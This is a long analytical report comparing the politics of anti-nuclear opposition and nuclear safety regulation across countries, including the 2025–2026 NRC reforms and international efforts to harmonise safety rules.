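Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* tests several explanations at once, using 18 rich democracies in the years before Chernobyl. Kolb estimated the share of intended reactors that anti-nuclear opposition had stopped in each country. This avoids a weakness in the figures that Koopmans and Duyvendak used, which depend heavily on a single forecast from 1974, even though some countries, including France, later enlarged their plans.

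Disagreement about nuclear power between and within political parties had the strongest correlation with stopped reactors. Hostile public opinion also mattered. The strength of the protest movement on its own did not, and neither did dependence on imported energy, often given as the reason for France's commitment. Open political institutions made a clear difference only when Kolb excluded the four countries that had never started a nuclear program from the analysis. A government that hasn't built anything yet loses little by giving up, so opponents in those countries may not need courts or friendly state governments.

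These correlations are fragile because there are so few countries, and Kolb had to judge what would have happened without protests. The causes are also hard to separate, since voters often take their opinions from politicians. Even the classification of countries is uncertain. Kolb counts Germany among the most open states because of its courts and federal system, while Kitschelt calls it closed and treats those same features as obstacles to carrying out policy.

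In *Nuclear Politics*, Jasper (1990) gives political leaders a larger role. After 100 interviews in France, Sweden and the United States, Jasper concluded that the three countries had very similar nuclear policies at the time of the 1973–74 oil crisis. France went on to build more reactors than it needed, the United States cancelled most of its orders, and Sweden finished its planned reactors but promised to close them by 2010. Jasper argues that institutions alone can't explain these differences, because leaders had real choices and their beliefs about the technology affected what they chose.

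French politics supports Jasper on this point. Support for nuclear power fell from 74% in 1974 to 47% in 1978, according to Delmas and Heiman. In the summer of 1977, tens of thousands of people marched on the site of the Superphénix fast reactor at Creys-Malville. One protester died and about 100 people were injured, but construction continued. Opponents then looked to the Socialists, who had been critical of the program. After winning the presidency in 1981, the Socialists cancelled a bitterly contested plant at Plogoff in Brittany but kept most of the program. Every major party now supported nuclear power, so opponents had no allies in government.

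French opponents of nuclear power did better when the Socialists needed the Greens. In 1997, a coalition of the Socialists, the Greens and other left-wing parties decided to close the Superphénix reactor. Before the 2012 election, the Socialists and Greens agreed to reduce nuclear power's share of electricity, and a 2015 law set a target of 50% by 2025. President Emmanuel Macron's government closed the two reactors at Fessenheim in 2020, as its predecessor had promised. But Macron's government had already postponed the 50% target, and parliament abolished the target in 2023. France had the same centralized constitution throughout, so the difference came from which parties were in government.

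### What 471 South Koreans decided

KHNP suspended work on two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, in July 2017. President Moon had promised during his campaign to cancel them, but they were already almost 30% complete and had cost about 1.6 trillion won. The government let a group of citizens decide whether to finish them.

An independent commission surveyed 20,006 people and chose 500 who reflected the population's age, sex, region and views on the project. They studied material from both sides for about a month and met for three days in October, and 471 finished the process. In the initial survey, 36.6% wanted to complete the reactors, 27.6% wanted to cancel them and the rest were undecided. In the final vote, 59.5% voted to complete them and 40.5% to cancel them.

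Of the same participants, 53.2% wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in general. The participants were more willing to finish reactors that had already cost a lot of money than to start new ones. Moon followed both recommendations, letting construction resume while going ahead with the gradual exit.

The vote was not legally binding, but the government had promised to respect it. The government had also chosen the question, and the citizens' group never had the power to decide on the nuclear exit as a whole. Five years later, President Yoon reversed the exit policy.

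This fits poorly with Delmas and Heiman's expectation that a centralized government will keep its promises to the industry. They adapted their model from the economists Levy and Spiller, who had argued that divided powers make promises more credible. South Korea since 2017 fits Levy and Spiller's argument better, because a strong president can protect reactors from protesters, but the next president can use the same power against the industry.

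### Local protest in China

Opponents of nuclear power in China have stopped individual projects, even though they can't vote the government out or rely on independent courts. Their best chance is often to persuade local officials, who may fear unrest or not want the plant nearby.

In 2011, retired officials in Wangjiang county in Anhui province petitioned against a nuclear plant planned at Pengze, across the Yangtze in Jiangxi province. They accused the developers of understating the nearby population and the earthquake risk. The county government took up their case, but Jiangxi's government wanted the plant. In October 2012, when the national government resumed approving reactors after Fukushima, it ruled out inland sites until 2015. More than a decade later, China was still building only on the coast, although companies had spent billions of yuan preparing Pengze and two other inland sites.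 Protest was one reason, but officials also worried that droughts could leave too little cooling water and that an accident could contaminate a river that supplies drinking water to millions.

Street protests have worked faster against plants that process nuclear fuel than against reactors. In July 2013, hundreds of people marched in Jiangmen, in Guangdong province, against a planned uranium-processing complex, and the city cancelled it the next day. In August 2016, the port city of Lianyungang suspended its bid for a plant to reprocess used fuel after several days of demonstrations.

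None of this has stopped the national program. The central government can give up a site or move a project to another province, and the coast has had enough room for the dozens of reactors the government wants.

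## How did the five safety regulators differ, and were the fast builders less safe?

Courts, voters and local officials can block a reactor, but a regulator makes the everyday decisions about safety and can reject a design, halt construction or keep a faulty plant closed. South Korea and China built reactors so quickly that one might suspect their regulators of being less strict.

### Who runs the regulators

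| Country | Regulator | Who chooses its leaders | Main funding | Separate from promotion since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | President, with the Senate's consent | Fees from the companies it regulates | 1975 |
| France | ASNR, formerly ASN | President (three of five members) and the heads of both houses of parliament (one each) | State budget | 2006 |
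| South Korea | Nuclear Safety and Security Commission | President, with parliament recommending four of nine members | State budget and operators' fees | 2011 |
| China | National Nuclear Safety Administration, in the environment ministry | Central government | State budget | 1998 |
| Germany | State ministries, under federal direction | Elected state governments | State budgets and operators' fees | Varied by state |

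In hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the American Atomic Energy Commission's experts testified that they doubted the emergency cooling systems and that their superiors had discouraged them from saying so. In 1974, Congress split the commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) explains that Congress left promotion under the president's control but put an independent body in charge of standards and licensing, because mixing them with politics and industry pressure had gone badly.

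France kept the promotion of nuclear power and its safety regulation together for much longer. From 1973 its inspectors worked for the industry ministry and relied on experts from the CEA, the state body that also developed reactors. EDF would propose a solution, the experts would criticize it, and the engineers would argue until they agreed. This was efficient because the participants were few and knew the design well, but outsiders couldn't easily tell how hard the engineers had challenged each other. In 2002 the government moved the experts into a separate institute, IRSN, and a 2006 law created an independent authority, ASN.

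The two bodies merged in January 2025 to form ASNR. ITIF counts the merger among the reforms that followed Flamanville 3. Supporters expected faster decisions, while many of the institute's staff feared that experts would find it harder to publish advice their employer might not like.

In South Korea, the science ministry, which also promoted nuclear research, regulated the plants until October 2011, seven months after the Fukushima accident began. France finished 58 light-water reactors before it had an independent regulator, and South Korea finished 21 of the 28 it has completed before it had one. Their quick construction is therefore not evidence that regulatory independence speeds construction or slows it.

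China's regulator was founded in 1984 and has been part of the environmental authorities since 1998, while other bodies promote nuclear power. However, its head is a vice-minister, no higher in rank than the head of CNNC, one of the state companies the regulator inspects.

Germany leaves licensing to its states, but the federal environment ministry can give them binding orders. In the 1980s, the government of North Rhine-Westphalia turned against a nearly finished fast reactor at Kalkar and held up its remaining permits. The federal minister overruled the state, and in 1990 the Constitutional Court confirmed the minister's right to do so. The project's backers abandoned the reactor the following year anyway. In this case the state's politicians made its regulator stricter, although political control is usually seen as a threat to safety.

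### Licenses and changing rules

Under the original American system, a utility needed two licenses. It received a construction permit based on a preliminary design, finished the design during construction, and then applied for an operating license. Opponents could demand a hearing at both stages, and the regulator could add requirements in between. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, for example, the regulator required plants to separate or shield the cables of their safety systems. In January 1984, a licensing board refused to license Byron, a nearly finished plant in Illinois, because it had no confidence in the contractors' quality checks. The owner got the license later that year, after an appeal and more hearings.

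In 1989 the NRC created an alternative process in which it can certify a reactor design in advance, and a utility can then apply for a combined license to build and operate a plant. The owner still has to show, through inspections and tests, that the finished plant matches the license. Another rule, which the NRC tightened in 1985, limits the changes the agency can require at licensed plants. Unless a change is needed for adequate protection, it must make the plant substantially safer and be worth the cost.

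Combined licensing removed the risk of a second full hearing on a finished plant, but it made mistakes during construction harder to correct. Vogtle 3 and 4 were the first reactors to receive such a license. In 2012, inspectors found that steel bars for the foundation of Vogtle 3 didn't match the approved design, and the owner had to get the license amended before pouring the concrete. A requirement to withstand an aircraft crash, added in 2009 while the application was under review, contributed to a redesign of the reactor's outer building.

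American rules often prescribe methods in detail. South Korea, whose first reactor was American, adapted many of these rules, while China based its own largely on IAEA standards. French regulators have tended to set goals and let EDF propose how to meet them. They also review every reactor each decade and expect older plants to move closer to the standard of newer ones. EDF can then plan improvements for a whole series of reactors, but unexpected defects still occur. After Flamanville 3's steel reactor vessel was in place, the regulator found too much carbon in parts of it and accepted the vessel only on condition that EDF replace the lid.

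German law required protection to match the current state of science and technology, so the standard could rise while a plant was under construction. The federal states also issued permits in stages, and residents could challenge each permit in court. The Convoy plants avoided much of this because the vendor and the authorities settled most of the design in advance.

South Korea and China also require separate permits to build and to operate, much like the old American system. Yet they built reactors in five to six years on average, so two-step licensing can't be the reason American construction was slow. It causes more delay when the design is unfinished and someone is ready to contest the second license.

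Residents can go to court in South Korea too. In 2017, judges ordered the cancellation of a life extension for the Wolsong 1 reactor. Two years later, a court found that two commissioners should not have voted on the permit for Shin-Kori 5 and 6, but let the permit stand because stopping construction would have cost too much. In China, developers must consult the public, but lawsuits have played almost no part in licensing.

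### Were the fast builders less safe?

The available data aren't good enough to rank the five countries by safety. Serious accidents are too rare to compare, and the more frequent events that countries count are poor measures of safety.

Fuel melted at Three Mile Island in 1979 and, on a smaller scale, in two of France's old gas-cooled reactors at Saint-Laurent, in 1969 and 1980. South Korea and China have had no meltdowns, but this is weak evidence of safety because each has accumulated only roughly 700 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). If a good reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year, a country with good reactors would have a 93% chance of getting through 700 reactor-years without one. If its reactors were ten times as dangerous, it would still have a 50% chance.

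Regulators also collect reports of smaller events, which they rate on an international scale from 0 to 7. EDF reports hundreds of significant events a year, nearly all at level 0 or 1, and South Korea's utility reports far fewer. France has more reactors, but it also expects its operators to report minor faults, so an operator that reports openly can look less safe than one that hides events. In 2012, the manager of South Korea's Kori 1 reactor kept a loss of power secret for a month. In December 1987, operators at Biblis A in Germany ran the reactor for hours with a safety valve wrongly open, and the public learned about it a year later from an American trade magazine.

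Unplanned automatic shutdowns are easier to compare because a reactor either shuts itself down or doesn't. American reactors averaged about seven a year in 1980 and now average well under one. South Korea and China also report low rates. But South Korea's rate was also low during the years when its reactors ran with forged certificates for their safety cables, because those cables only mattered in an accident. The count also excludes incidents like the one at Hanbit 1 in May 2019, when the reactor's power rose to 18% during a test with a limit of 5%. The operators should have shut it down at once but took more than 11 hours.

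The same problem has occurred under an independent regulator. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid from the cooling water had eaten through about 15 centimeters of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant's official performance indicators had been good. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection by several weeks, and its inspector general later concluded that the staff had done so largely to save the owner money.

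Workers' radiation doses depend on how much maintenance a plant does as well as how well it protects its staff, so a low dose could mean careful work or too little maintenance. In the 2010s, the combined dose of all workers at an average French reactor was about 0.7 person-sieverts a year, more than at comparable American reactors. But EDF was refurbishing an aging fleet, and replacing a worn pipe exposes workers to radiation while making an accident less likely.

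All five countries have also invited IAEA teams to review their regulators. A 2010 mission to China recommended more staff and money for the regulator, and a follow-up in 2016 found that it had made significant progress. The teams don't rank countries, and they mostly study laws and procedures. One team visited South Korea in July 2011, when the forged certificates had been in use for years, but the forgeries were exposed only through anonymous tips.

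Weaknesses are easier to see in individual cases than in these averages. At Hanbit 4, which South Korea built in the early 1990s, inspectors later found about 140 cavities in the concrete of the containment building, one of them 157 centimeters deep. The reactor was closed from 2017 to 2022. The builders had worked fast and done a poor job, and nobody noticed for two decades. But Flamanville 3, which was built slowly, also had dozens of bad welds, so taking longer does not guarantee quality.

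A 2021 fuel rod leak at Taishan 1 in China allows a rare comparison of how two countries handle the same reactor design. Taishan 1 is an EPR, like Flamanville 3 in France, and EDF owns a minority stake in it. The Chinese regulator let it keep running because radioactivity in the cooling water was within permitted limits. EDF said it would have shut the reactor down if it were in France, and the Chinese operator did so about a week later. This suggests that China accepted a smaller margin of safety, although the leak stayed inside the plant and one decision isn't enough to judge a whole regulator.

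South Korea's safety checks had serious failures, and China's record is harder to judge because outsiders see less of it. But there is no good evidence that the fast builders' reactors were more dangerous overall. Much of their speed came from repeating designs that the regulator had already examined, which saves time without weakening the review.

### The American rewrite since 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. Power Magazine reported that the order also set deadlines for licensing decisions, with 18 months for new reactors and 12 months for the continued operation of existing ones. The license for Vogtle 3 and 4 had taken almost four years. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) connects the changes to Trump's goal of quadrupling nuclear output as AI data centers raise demand for electricity.

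The reformers argue that the NRC can save time without lowering its standards. Hearings on contested applications often took years, partly because they waited for the staff to finish its technical review. Under a rule announced in October 2026, hearings start as soon as the NRC accepts an objection for hearing, and most should end within about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Another rule lets companies reuse test data from reactors built under Energy Department or military programs. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) notes that companies must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

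In March 2026 the NRC also finished a new licensing framework for advanced reactors, known as Part 53. Officials expect it to shorten reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of an application, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue against the reforms in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They object that the 18-month limit applies to any type of reactor, even one whose safety features nobody has evaluated before. They also criticize a pilot program in which the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, authorizes test reactors without an NRC license and promises them a faster route to a commercial license. AI companies are investing in the firms that would supply their power, which Guerra and Khlaaf fear could make those firms less attentive to safety.

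They also doubt that faster licensing can deliver what the AI companies want. The companies have asked for 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028, but a nuclear plant often takes 10 to 20 years to develop, and only five small modular reactors are operating worldwide. An 18-month review would have saved the Vogtle reactors less than two and a half years, while construction took about a decade. ITIF, which wants more reactors, reports that nobody in France thinks regulation is the only thing holding nuclear power back.

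### Giving up "as low as reasonably achievable"

The most disputed proposal, which the NRC made in July 2026, would drop a radiation rule known as ALARA. American rules limit a worker's dose to 5 rem a year, and ALARA also requires plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below that limit. The proposal would keep the limit but replace ALARA with specified precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limit.

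Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant whom McDermott quotes, says ALARA created a "moving target" for regulation. ALARA can also have perverse effects. Kathryn Higley, who heads the national council on radiation protection, gives the example of a worker who wears a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a small dose. The worker moves more slowly and may suffer more from the heat than from the radiation.

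But Higley is also concerned about the 5 rem limit itself. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of no more than 2 rem a year. The NRC had earlier decided against matching this, partly because American workers' doses were already lower, and ALARA was one reason for that. Without ALARA, the case for keeping the 5 rem limit is weaker. The NRC expects doses to stay far below the limit because working in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive.

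Guerra and Khlaaf had feared that the NRC would also abandon the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation carries a risk proportional to its size. The White House's executive order had questioned the model, but the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the NRC's proposal calls it "the most appropriate" basis for radiation protection.

### How independent is the NRC now?

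Congress had protected NRC commissioners from dismissal except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member who had the same kind of protection.

The Regulatory Review concludes that the NRC is no longer independent and that nuclear accidents are now more likely unless the NRC, the industry, insurers and Congress do more to prevent them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* is more cautious about the law: it says that the Court ruled only on the trade commission, but that similar protections at other agencies are on "precarious legal footing".

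A commissioner who expects to be fired for refusing a license may not wait for a court to settle the question. The NRC still differs from China's regulator in that the Senate must confirm its members and opponents can sue over its decisions. But courts usually act after the NRC has granted a license, and judges aren't trained in reactor engineering. The prediction of more accidents is plausible, but testing it against accident statistics could take decades.

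The NRC has not finished rewriting its rules. In March 2026, NRC officials said they were on target to meet the November 23 deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). But as of September, the NRC planned to finish 15 of the 28 rules after the deadline, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Those 15 include the radiation rule and the main changes to reactor licensing, both planned for February 2027.

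In November the NRC also narrowed the work of its independent advisory committee of reactor experts. This rule had appeared on the planning list as a "rescission" of the committee's functions. The announced version keeps the committee but directs its reviews to novel designs and important safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

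## How far did nuclear safety rules converge across borders?

The NRC is rewriting its rules without any other country's consent, and every national regulator has much the same freedom. Governments have still spent more than 30 years trying to make their safety regimes more alike. Nearly all countries with reactors now share the same principles. Detailed requirements have converged mainly in Europe, and each country still decides for itself which reactors may run.

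### A treaty that works by asking questions

After Chernobyl, governments wanted the countries with Soviet-designed reactors to commit to making them safer, but strict technical rules might have kept those countries from signing. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996, therefore contains general obligations. Each member country must have a safety law and an independent regulator, check the siting, design and construction of its plants, and prepare and test emergency plans. The treaty imposes no sanctions on countries that neglect these duties, according to *Nuclear Safety* (2010), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

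The Convention on Nuclear Safety relies on peer review. About every three years, each country writes a report on how it meets its obligations, and the others send written questions. Delegates then meet for two weeks in Vienna, in groups that mix countries with large and small nuclear programs. They present their reports, answer more questions and agree on what each country should work on. Although nobody can order a country to change its safety regime, *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) explains that it may need to do so if many others raise the same concern.

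The latest meeting took place in April 2026, when the treaty had 98 parties, including Euratom, the European Union's nuclear community. According to the IAEA's *10th Review Meeting of the Contracting Parties* (2026), they had sent each other 5,481 written questions and left only 79 unanswered. Thirteen parties, none of which has a nuclear power plant, wrote no report, and China submitted its report late. Perhaps more worrying, the groups still used different methods to decide what counted as good practice, despite new checklists meant to make them consistent.

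Outsiders can now see more of the process. Only 36 countries published their reports in 2014, but all did in 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention* (2017). The group discussions remain confidential.

It is hard to tell whether any of this has made reactors safer. Most governments that answered the GAO survey thought the treaty was useful, but half said its lack of performance measures limited its value. Only 32 of the 64 parties replied, and they were judging a process they took part in.

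Japan shows the Convention's limits most clearly. In its 2010 report, Japan declared that it "has ensured implementation" of the Convention, and the Fukushima accident followed in March 2011. Hibbs concludes that Japan had probably fallen short of the provisions on independent regulation and safe siting. Other governments could ask why Japan's regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, but they couldn't make Japan change this.

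The treaty is even weaker when one party occupies another's plant. Russian forces have held Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant since 2022. The UK government said in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that the occupation prevented Ukraine's regulator from exercising effective control. Russia is also a party to the Convention and took part in the same review meeting.

### Switzerland's failed amendment

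Soon after Fukushima, Switzerland and Russia proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and peer reviews compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

In December 2013, Switzerland proposed a narrower change, an addition to the Convention's article on design and construction. Countries would have to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that would contaminate the surrounding land for a long time. The contentious part was the requirement that "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants". Switzerland had also wanted to stop the building of more "Generation II" reactors, a loose term for designs from roughly the 1970s and 1980s. According to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*, that idea was dropped during the early discussions because the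 term was too ambiguous.

Countries with older reactors, above all the United States, objected that they would have to close those reactors. Some modern safety features are very expensive or impossible to add to an old plant. One example is a core catcher, a structure under the reactor that holds molten fuel and lets it cool. Engineers can easily include one in a new design, but adding one to a finished plant could mean rebuilding the floor under a radioactive reactor.

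European governments mostly supported the amendment. They had for years required owners to upgrade old plants, and Hibbs argues that the owners could afford the upgrades because they had long been monopolies in regulated markets. American owners faced more competition and preferred cheaper measures, which they and the NRC considered effective. Both sides could therefore believe they were handling old reactors responsibly, although the amendment would have cost the Americans far more.

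Reactor vendors also worried about losing sales. Westinghouse's American AP1000 is designed to keep molten fuel inside the reactor vessel, while the French EPR and the Russian VVER-1000 use a core catcher outside it. If the parties later decided that the new paragraph required a core catcher, Westinghouse would lose sales to its French and Russian competitors. Vendors urged their governments to prevent such outcomes. Hibbs thinks this lobbying may have influenced some governments, but he doesn't show that it changed any country's position.

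In April 2014, two thirds of the parties voted to hold a diplomatic conference on the proposal. A working group led by Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador and now head of the IAEA, prepared the conference. The treaty allows a two-thirds majority to adopt an amendment, but three quarters of the parties must then ratify it. The working group preferred consensus, so a few determined opponents could block the proposal. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, American and Russian officials sought a compromise because they thought imposing EU standards everywhere would be divisive. Russia had wanted compulsory standards less than four years earlier.

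On February 9, 2015, the conference met in Vienna and adopted a non-binding declaration, the text of which appears in the IAEA's *Diplomatic Conference to consider a Proposal by Switzerland to amend the Convention* (2015). The Vienna Declaration keeps most of the Swiss aims for new plants. For existing plants, it calls on countries to assess safety regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements. France's regulator called the outcome a setback because it added no legal obligations. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, explained that domestic reasons would have kept too many countries from ratifying the amendment.

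The declaration is not binding, but it has had some influence. Countries now report on how they follow it, and regulators reviewing the EPR wrote a joint paper on how well that design complies. Its influence is clearest in new designs, which most countries were already willing to improve, and it did much less to settle the argument about old reactors.

### Why Europe went further

The European Union already had binding rules of this kind. It adopted a nuclear safety directive in 2009 and strengthened it in July 2014, while the Swiss amendment was still under discussion. The revised directive requires member states to ensure that new plants are designed to avoid radioactive releases that happen too early for people nearby to take protective measures, or that are so large that the measures can't be limited in area or time. For older plants, the same objective is a reference for making "reasonably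 practicable" improvements.

The EU's rule for old plants is therefore not much stricter than the Vienna Declaration, but it is legally binding. If a government fails to put the directive into effect, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines. The directive also requires an independent regulator and a full safety review of each plant at least every ten years. At least every six years, national regulators must examine one technical topic together. They chose aging equipment for the first of these joint reviews, in 2017, and fire protection for the second.

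The directives leave most technical details to national regulators. The heads of these regulators founded the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) in 1999, and it tries to align those details. Its members have agreed on more than 300 "reference levels", specific requirements that they promise to include in their national rules. They then check each other's progress.

After Fukushima, where the tsunami was more than twice as high as the plant's design assumed, WENRA added a reference level for natural hazards such as floods and earthquakes. In general, plants must withstand events so severe that worse ones occur no more than once in 10,000 years on average. A plant that just meets this standard has a 0.6% chance of facing a worse flood in 60 years of operation. If the standard were once in 1,000 years, the chance would be about 6%. A shared principle that plants should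 be safe from floods would permit either standard.

Europe went further partly because it already had the institutions. The 1957 Euratom treaty created a common body of nuclear law and gave a court authority over it. In 2002, in a case about Euratom's accession to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the court confirmed that this authority extended to the safety of nuclear plants. Even so, several governments, including Britain and Germany, resisted the Commission's first proposed directive in 2003, and the EU did not agree on a weaker one until 2009.

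The EU could also offer membership, which the Convention couldn't. Before Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria joined, they had to agree to close a total of eight Soviet-designed reactors that the EU believed could not be upgraded at a reasonable cost. The EU helped pay for the closures. Lithuania gave up a plant that supplied most of its electricity, which critical questions at a review meeting would not have persuaded any country to do.

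Europe's geography probably also helped. Many of its plants are near a border, and countries without reactors, such as Austria, have pressed their neighbors for stricter rules. But cost seems at least as important. Western European governments had already made their utilities pay for many of the upgrades, so they could agree to common rules without having to close many of their own plants.

Germany and France made opposite choices about deployment under the same directives. Common European rules also didn't make it easy to agree on a particular reactor. Regulators who reviewed the EPR together reported in MDEP's *EPR Working Group Closure Report* (2021) that harmonization was only "slightly easier" among EU members.

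### Operators who inspect each other

Nuclear operators have also developed common standards without a treaty. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years to watch people work and grade the plant. INPO shares the grades privately with the companies' chief executives, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. The companies have a strong reason to take part because an accident at one plant would hurt them all.

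At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, this pressure worked only after a regulator used its power to close the plant. INPO had criticized the plant's management in peer reviews for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives left within months.

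The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended the idea to other countries in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Nearly every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it, including the Chinese, Russian and American ones. An engineer from one country can therefore examine a control room in another even when their governments have poor relations. After Fukushima, WANO began reviewing plants every four years instead of every six, and started reviewing all new plants before they begin operating.

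WANO has less leverage over its members than INPO does, because most of them don't share a regulator or an insurer. Fukushima's owner, TEPCO, was a member, and so was KHNP while its reactors ran with cables whose certificates had been forged. WANO's reviews are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many accidents they may have prevented.

Peer review by operators also overlaps with peer review by governments. INPO helped the NRC write *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) for the latest review under the Convention.

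### One reactor design before several regulators

The EPR reactor is a good test of whether regulators will accept each other's decisions. French and German companies began developing it around 1990, and experts from both countries drew up joint safety guidelines for it. Germany then turned against nuclear power and never ordered one, but utilities in Finland, France, China and Britain did. An American company also planned to build one.

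Regulators from Finland, France and the United States formed a joint working group in January 2008, and five other countries later joined. Its members visited construction sites together, compared safety calculations and published seven common positions on parts of the reactor design. Canada finished its review and left in 2012. The NRC, the US regulator, left in 2016 after its review was suspended, so the United States never approved the design. The regulators of China, Finland, France and Britain each wrote their own safety evaluation and issued their own licenses.

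According to MDEP, different national rules limited how much the group could harmonize. The projects were also at different stages, so a question that was urgent in one country might not have come up yet in another. Regulators couldn't always share design information because some of it was commercially confidential. When they couldn't agree on a common position, they sometimes wrote a technical report explaining why their requirements differed.

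### Did Britain demand 7,000 changes?

Hinkley Point C, in the west of England, is the best-documented example of what these differences might cost. In January 2024, EDF announced further delays and cost increases there. It said it had "substantially adapted" the design of Flamanville 3, in France, to British regulations, with 7,000 changes, 35% more steel and 25% more concrete than the French plant.

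Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) disagreed in its *Hinkley Point C project update*, saying that its requirements were broadly similar to those in France and were not the main reason for the extra steel and concrete. ONR (2024) then investigated where the figure of 7,000 came from.

EDF and its supplier, Areva, proposed 82 changes while regulators were assessing the design and before the site received its license. Regulators accepted 28 of them at the end of the main assessment and the other 54 while settling the remaining issues. The 7,000 changes seem to have come later. ONR believes that about 5,000 date from the basic design work of 2014–2018 and about 2,000 from the detailed design stage in 2019.

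Nobody has published a breakdown of the 5,000. EDF classed only 7% of the detailed-design changes as having a significant impact, which would be about 140 out of 2,000. Not all of these were about safety, because the category also included changes that were expensive or caused long delays. Most of the others were presumably minor, such as corrections to documents. Some of the 7,000 changes came from experience at other EPRs, and others from conditions at the site or from rules that ONR doesn't enforce.

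EDF's complaint still has some basis, because one change on ONR's list can lead to hundreds on EDF's. EDF told ONR that the number of cabinets holding the protection system's electronics had risen from 18 to 36. The extra electronics produced more heat, so the plant needed more ventilation. EDF concluded that this ventilation was important enough to safety to need backup systems of a different type. Some existing suppliers may have been unable to provide equipment of the required standard. Engineers added a floor to two of the buildings that house the safety systems to make room for the extra equipment.

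The extra concrete is harder to attribute to the regulator. EDF told ONR that the main construction contract used about 21% more concrete than the 2010 estimate. ONR estimates that the building changes agreed during the design assessment added less than 5%. It attributes much of the rest to different ground conditions, additional buildings the site needed and improvements EDF chose to make.

Both sides had a reason to present the figures as they did. EDF had to explain large cost overruns, and ONR was investigating its own influence. ONR accepts that the changes took more effort than EDF and Areva had expected. It also points out that British law lets a company refuse a safety improvement if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and that EDF never made this argument. But a company that needs many more approvals from a regulator may decide that the argument isn't worth making.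 The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that British requirements caused some expensive redesign, but far less than a reader would expect from the figure of 7,000 changes.

### The same objection, two solutions

The changes to the control systems were among the most important. These systems include automatic functions that shut down the reactor if something goes wrong, and a second system is supposed to take over if the first fails. In the EPR that EDF and Areva originally proposed for Britain, both systems ran on software, were closely connected and used technology that came from the same company. The same programming error could therefore disable both.

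Suppose each of two systems fails once in every 10,000 times the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, both will fail once in 100 million times. But if 1% of each system's failures come from an error they share, both will fail about once in a million times, or 100 times as often. Making each system more reliable doesn't help much if they still share that error.

The Finnish and French regulators found the same problem as Britain's, and in 2009 the three issued a joint statement asking for improvements. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 and Britain's Hinkley Point C received a backup system that uses fixed wiring and no software. ONR notes that this also protects the plant against cyberattacks. At Flamanville 3, where the design was further along, the French regulator instead allowed some safety functions to be duplicated across the two existing systems.

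The three regulators therefore agreed on the requirement but approved different designs. ONR made its own assessment, but it also used Finland's decision as evidence. Because Olkiluoto 3 already had a hardwired backup, it was hard to argue that adding one at Hinkley would be unreasonable.

Some British changes have since spread to France. ONR asked EDF and Areva to show that fibrous insulation wouldn't break loose in an accident and clog the filters that protect the cooling system. EDF eventually replaced nearly all of it at Hinkley with metal insulation, and has taken a similar approach in the EPR2, the revised design it plans to build in France. The difference between regulators was expensive at Hinkley, but it may make later French reactors safer. ONR might never have raised the question if it had accepted the French approval.

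### Joint reviews since the EPR

The EPR group was part of the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP), which regulators set up in 2006 to share the work of reviewing new reactors. MDEP's 16 members included the regulators of the United States, France, South Korea and China, according to NEA's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme Phase 1 Summary Report*. The groups on the EPR, the American AP1000 and the South Korean APR1400 closed in 2021. MDEP continued with a new structure, but NEA's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme Annual Report* (2026) lists only six members: Argentina, China, Hungary, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. MDEP's two groups on specific designs now cover Russian and Chinese reactors.

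The members had decided to end the original MDEP before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war wasn't the reason. But most Western regulators now do their joint work outside MDEP. Even at its largest, MDEP was never meant to replace national approval. Its common positions are recommendations, and each regulator keeps full authority over its own licenses.

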